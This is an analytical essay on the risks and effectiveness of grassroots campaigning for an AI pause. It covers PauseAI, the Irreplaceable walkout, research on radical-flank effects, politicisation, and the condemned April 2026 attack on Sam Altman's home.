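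They also rely on members to watch for co-option. An Australian director described a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would consider how much companies add to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national chapters, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham consortium, and gave examples from greenwashing.

These powers could stop a rogue chapter, but they are much weaker against a legally separate group with a similar name. One reader told da Rui and Fournes that the public will judge PauseAI and PauseAI US together until one of them changes its name, whatever disclaimers they issue. The charter also cannot stop a politician from offering campaigners a transparency law instead of the pause they asked for, and it gives little protection if PauseAI's own leaders decide to play down the risk of extinction.

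### The London march and the jobs campaign

One participant in the February 2026 London march complained of something like this. PauseAI's British chapter organised the march with Pull the Plug, which opposes the harms of current AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The day ended with an assembly. Da Rui and Fournes say that people there who had come because of present harms converged on the pause "of their own accord".

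The participant, who commented on their post, remembered it differently. People sat at tables of about eight and described their worries, and one person from each table summarised them. Existential risk was on several of the lists, but only because some people had arrived already believing in it, and the participant did not think anyone had changed their mind. The organisers had agreed on the pause as the official demand before the march. The participant also said that PauseAI's representative gave a speech that did not mention existential risk, and that its campaigns to British MPs often left it out too.

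This is one person's memory, but it is more detailed than PauseAI's account and comes from a sympathiser who was considering a donation. If it is accurate, PauseAI's own speaker, rather than new recruits, diluted the message that day by leaving out the gravest risks, perhaps to suit a mixed audience.

PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" deliberately takes a similar approach, using fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction with people PauseAI would not otherwise reach. The French chapter ran a survey that *Le Monde* reported, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, signed up six partner organisations and collected more than seventy personal testimonies. It estimates that supporters sent over 1,000 emails to decision-makers. The campaign also leads back to PauseAI's central demand, because it asks participants to add their concerns to a public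 record of people calling for a pause.

But these figures cover people who joined because they were worried about jobs, and they don't show how many later came to care about extinction. PauseAI could easily find out by asking new members what worries them most when they join and again six months later.

### "Freeze AI Now"

Leicht was advising people who could choose not to build a movement, but within a year others had started one. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded a nonprofit called Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. On 20 October it held a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development.

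Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, as well as AI risk groups such as Stop the AI Race and Evitable. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is listed.

The crowds in local reports were small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a state college near New York City. A broad coalition backed by a union and several national organisations did not produce a large protest, at least in these places.

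Existential risk was prominent in the call to walk out but much less visible on the day. Irreplaceable opened with warnings from people inside the industry, beginning with an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and then turned to jobs, climate and surveillance. At the walkout, one sign in San Francisco demanded water for people instead of data centres. The students News 12 quoted were worried about entry-level jobs and classmates who could no longer write an essay, though one at Fordham University did call AI dangerous. Speakers in Boston planned to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Reporters choose whom to quote, so this coverage is weak evidence of what the marchers believed,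 but it is what a politician following the news would have seen.

News outlets also described the demand more loosely. KQED described a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set guardrails, and News 12 said students were calling for stronger regulations. A freeze that lasts until Congress passes some rules is much weaker than one that lasts until developers can show their systems are safe, because Congress could end the first with a law about water use and chatbots in schools.

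Irreplaceable has three long-term aims: a say for the public in how companies use AI, a stake in the economy it creates, and a slowdown to prevent systems that pose existential risks. Leicht predicts that Congress will grant the first two without the third. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* offers some protection against this, because the group wants every politician who seeks its support in 2028 to endorse all three. It then wants a federal law in 2029 and binding rules by 1 January 2030, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity. If members of Congress offer help with jobs and electricity bills in exchange for dropping that barrier, the nurses, students and climate groups will have to decide whether to refuse.

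## Could grassroots campaigning set the cause back?

Even a campaign that mentions extinction in every speech could make a pause less likely. Politicians might decide that the public support was manufactured, or blame experts for what activists do. The pause might become identified with one party. Frightening messages might push an unstable person towards violence, and harsh criticism of AI companies might alienate the safety researchers who work there.

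### Support that looks bought

Leicht thinks politicians treat a movement as a sample of public opinion. If 5,000 people campaign against AI, a politician cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they may reflect. But the campaigners reveal very little about anybody else if AI safety donors paid to find and organise them. Leicht expects politicians who learn of this to start discounting unprompted letters too. Such a campaign is usually called astroturfing, which means passing off organised or paid activity as spontaneous public feeling.

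He uses the 2025 Senate vote on a moratorium on state AI laws to show what the field could lose. In his view, senators believed that opposition to the moratorium was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good response. They might have had one if groups with AI safety funding had spent the previous months organising the populist right. He says senior administration officials already track the field's funding and dismiss much of the advice they can link to its main donors.

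PauseAI has the kind of donor he worries about. The Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder, according to Goldman, and Elmore has said that the institute also funds PauseAI US. Still, most members are unpaid, and PauseAI is open about organising them. Bergan's Michigan trial also suggests that prompted calls to legislators can work, though the legislators may not have known that a consulting firm had organised the calls. In a campaign on AI, industry lobbyists would have good reason to tell legislators that the calls were prompted.

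### Blaming experts for activists

Leicht also thinks experts will suffer for campaigners' mistakes. Few outsiders know the arguments or history of AI safety, so a badly judged protest may be the first thing they hear about it. Opponents can then use the protest against everyone in the field, especially if the same donors fund both the protesters and the policy experts.

In 2023, Elmore often heard the fear that campaigning would backfire, usually because AI companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers if campaigners were uncooperative. She replied that, in her experience of animal advocacy, radical vegans had made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, could celebrate an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson on social media. She also expected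 any one campaigner's behaviour to matter less as more people formed their own opinions about AI.

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's extreme wing has on its moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Everyone read about two activist groups. The first either marched peacefully or used tactics such as damaging property, and its demand was either modest or extreme. In the climate experiment, the extreme demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The second group was always the same and demonstrated peacefully.

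In two experiments, participants supported an activist group less when it used radical tactics, and supported a more moderate group more. Support for the moderate climate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on the researchers' scale, apparently because it looked less radical by comparison. Extreme demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

That is a problem for Elmore's argument, because PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics. She expected calls for a pause to make smaller reforms look moderate, but in these experiments only radical tactics had that effect. Elmore rejects such tactics, and says she expelled the future founders of Stop AI, a group that protests at AI companies' offices, from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. If the results carry over to AI, Stop AI's radical tactics may help PauseAI more than PauseAI's marches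 help policy experts.

Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) examined Just Stop Oil's disruption of the M25, London's orbital motorway. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests, according to *Radical tactics can increase support*, a summary of the research. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. However, people were not randomly assigned to become more aware, so a growing interest in climate news could have raised both their awareness and their support.

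Cathy Rogers, who worked on that study, gave Transformer another example. Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular, but she credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. She added that violence can taint a whole movement.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports less encouraging results from an experiment with 8,001 French people, nearly three times as many as Simpson and colleagues had. Extreme protests made people less supportive of the group responsible, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. These drops were larger when the protest was more extreme, and the contrast with an extreme group did not increase support for a moderate one.

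Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies in which disruption alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for climate action. In a survey experiment on protesters who obstruct the public, Philippe Joly also found that people disliked the tactics but did not significantly change their view of the goals.

Disruptive activists tend to make themselves unpopular, and the evidence is mixed on whether the rest of the movement suffers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns tactics that PauseAI forbids, so it gives little reason to think that a lawful march or a polite letter does harm.

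Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, and he doubts it could in AI. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' research could easily tell the groups apart because each had its own name and description. The researchers warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were closely aligned.

People confuse AI groups even when opponents don't encourage it. In a discussion among effective altruists, one commenter blamed PauseAI after protesters interrupted a talk with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer. The commenter then learned from a friend that the protesters were from Stop AI. If someone who follows these debates can confuse the two groups, a busy legislator probably will too.

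### One party's cause

Elmore thought in 2023 that the biggest danger of advocacy was politicisation. She imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to pause AI. Overnight, anyone who wanted to regulate AI would seem to be on Trump's side, and his opponents would start to sympathise with people who want AI developed as fast as possible. Her only remedy was a coalition too diverse to pigeonhole, which is harder to keep focused on extinction. But she thought AI would become a party issue whether or not campaigners got involved.

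Neither American party was closely identified with the issue in the first half of 2026. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had led opposition from the right to the moratorium on state AI laws. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders helped lead a populist backlash against the industry. In February 2026, according to Transformer, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Trump's administration had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, but it also banned the model Fable.

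The left may now be more likely than the right to adopt the issue as its own. A Republican who saw which unions and climate groups backed October's walkout might reasonably conclude that a freeze was a left-wing cause. AI's unpopularity alone would not prevent this. Transformer cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, but a net figure can hide a wide gap between the parties.

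The AI industry's political funding supports Elmore's view that AI would become political anyway. In August 2025, a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its pro-AI agenda and oppose those who do not. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. Even $75 million is at least 125 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

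Leading the Future launched six months before PauseAI and its partners drew 300 people to a street protest in London, so it is hard to argue that a mass movement provoked it. A larger movement could still lead opponents to spend more. A legislator who publicly supports a pause now has to consider the risk of a well-funded challenger as well as the letters she receives.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

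Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of the attack. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He faces state and federal charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

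The lawyer for the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house in April says his client was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). On 8 July a judge scheduled the man's preliminary hearing for 19 August. Within 48 hours of the attack, police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to him.

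The suspect had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, an online chat service, about two years earlier. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had held no role in the group, joined no campaign and attended no event.

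Goldman links him to a December 2025 message saying it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. KRDO reports that he also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. One of Stop AI's leaders also wants to give people "something other than violence to do".

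The suspect's history fits both views. He spent two years on the edge of a peaceful movement and, if the charges are true, turned to violence anyway. But he never took part in a campaign. PauseAI cites this to show that he was not one of its activists, but it also means he never used the peaceful outlet its campaigns offer. If he was psychotic, his case may be weak evidence of how other frightened people would behave.

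An incident in November 2025 is harder to reconcile with the outlet argument. Callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. He already had an outlet in the protest group he had helped found. Before he disappeared, he had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. According to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI notified the security teams of the major AI companies, though it said it knew of no specific threat. Nobody would have been in a position to give that warning about a man acting alone.

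Campaigners aren't the only people who spread alarm about AI. After the April attack, Altman called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that in 2015 he had himself called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anyone could have come across that idea without hearing of PauseAI. Transformer also notes that climate activists have issued dire warnings for decades without prompting the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

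People who work on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Some Reddit and Instagram users with no obvious link to the field celebrated it. Wasow's findings on the 1960s suggest that repeated attacks could seriously damage the political prospects of a pause, although he studied violent protests rather than lone attackers.

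Campaigners can at least be careful about how they describe the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to AI companies' race was to go to their labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. The established organisation's need to disown a new hire's words is a small example of the guilt by association that Leicht fears.

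### Safety researchers and effective altruists

Elmore spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism. In a post seeking money for PauseAI US's work in 2026, she told effective altruists that she no longer considered herself one of them. She called working at an AI lab "evil" and alleged that Open Philanthropy, a major EA funder, had rejected pause advocacy to serve Anthropic's interests. She complained that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause.

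The discussion that followed showed how this approach can backfire. Elmore accused one critic of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Another reader replied that the critic had worked with one of Elmore's staff on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, and that she should consider hiring him. A third reader asked what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost, but got no figures.

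Some readers took her side. One thought her antagonism would attract people who cared about AI but were tired of EA's professional culture. Another doubted that EA as a whole opposed her, because PauseAI US had ranked well in the previous year's donation election and many of her posts had been popular.

Her hostility to people who work at AI companies may matter more than her disagreement with EA. Sign-ups surged after Coxon left Anthropic, which showed how useful worried insiders can be to campaigners. Public criticism might encourage more of them to leave, or it might make them reluctant to be seen with campaigners, and we can't tell from Coxon's resignation which is more likely.

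The PauseAI federation takes a gentler approach. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it asks members to be welcoming and to act in good faith. But the federation's break with PauseAI US protects it only if people know the two are separate. In April 2026, Transformer described Elmore as the founder of PauseAI's "US branch", and Goldman called her "Pause AI's Elmore" despite explaining that the organisations were separate.

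Several prominent people in AI safety have become less comfortable with relying on private influence. Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's biggest mistakes. Common answers were that the field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said the field had put fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image, though none of these criticisms amounts to support for street protests.

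Yudkowsky and Soares have gone further. Their circle had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but in 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience, and Soares spoke at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* had already brought in at least one campaigner, Sherman, a television and video producer who says he knew nothing about AI until he came across it.

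Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, remained sceptical in late 2025. He expected passionate people who understood AI poorly to overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. Leicht still opposed building a popular movement in April 2026, but he conceded to Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between the small community that thinks it is on the inside and everyone else, and said he had no solution.
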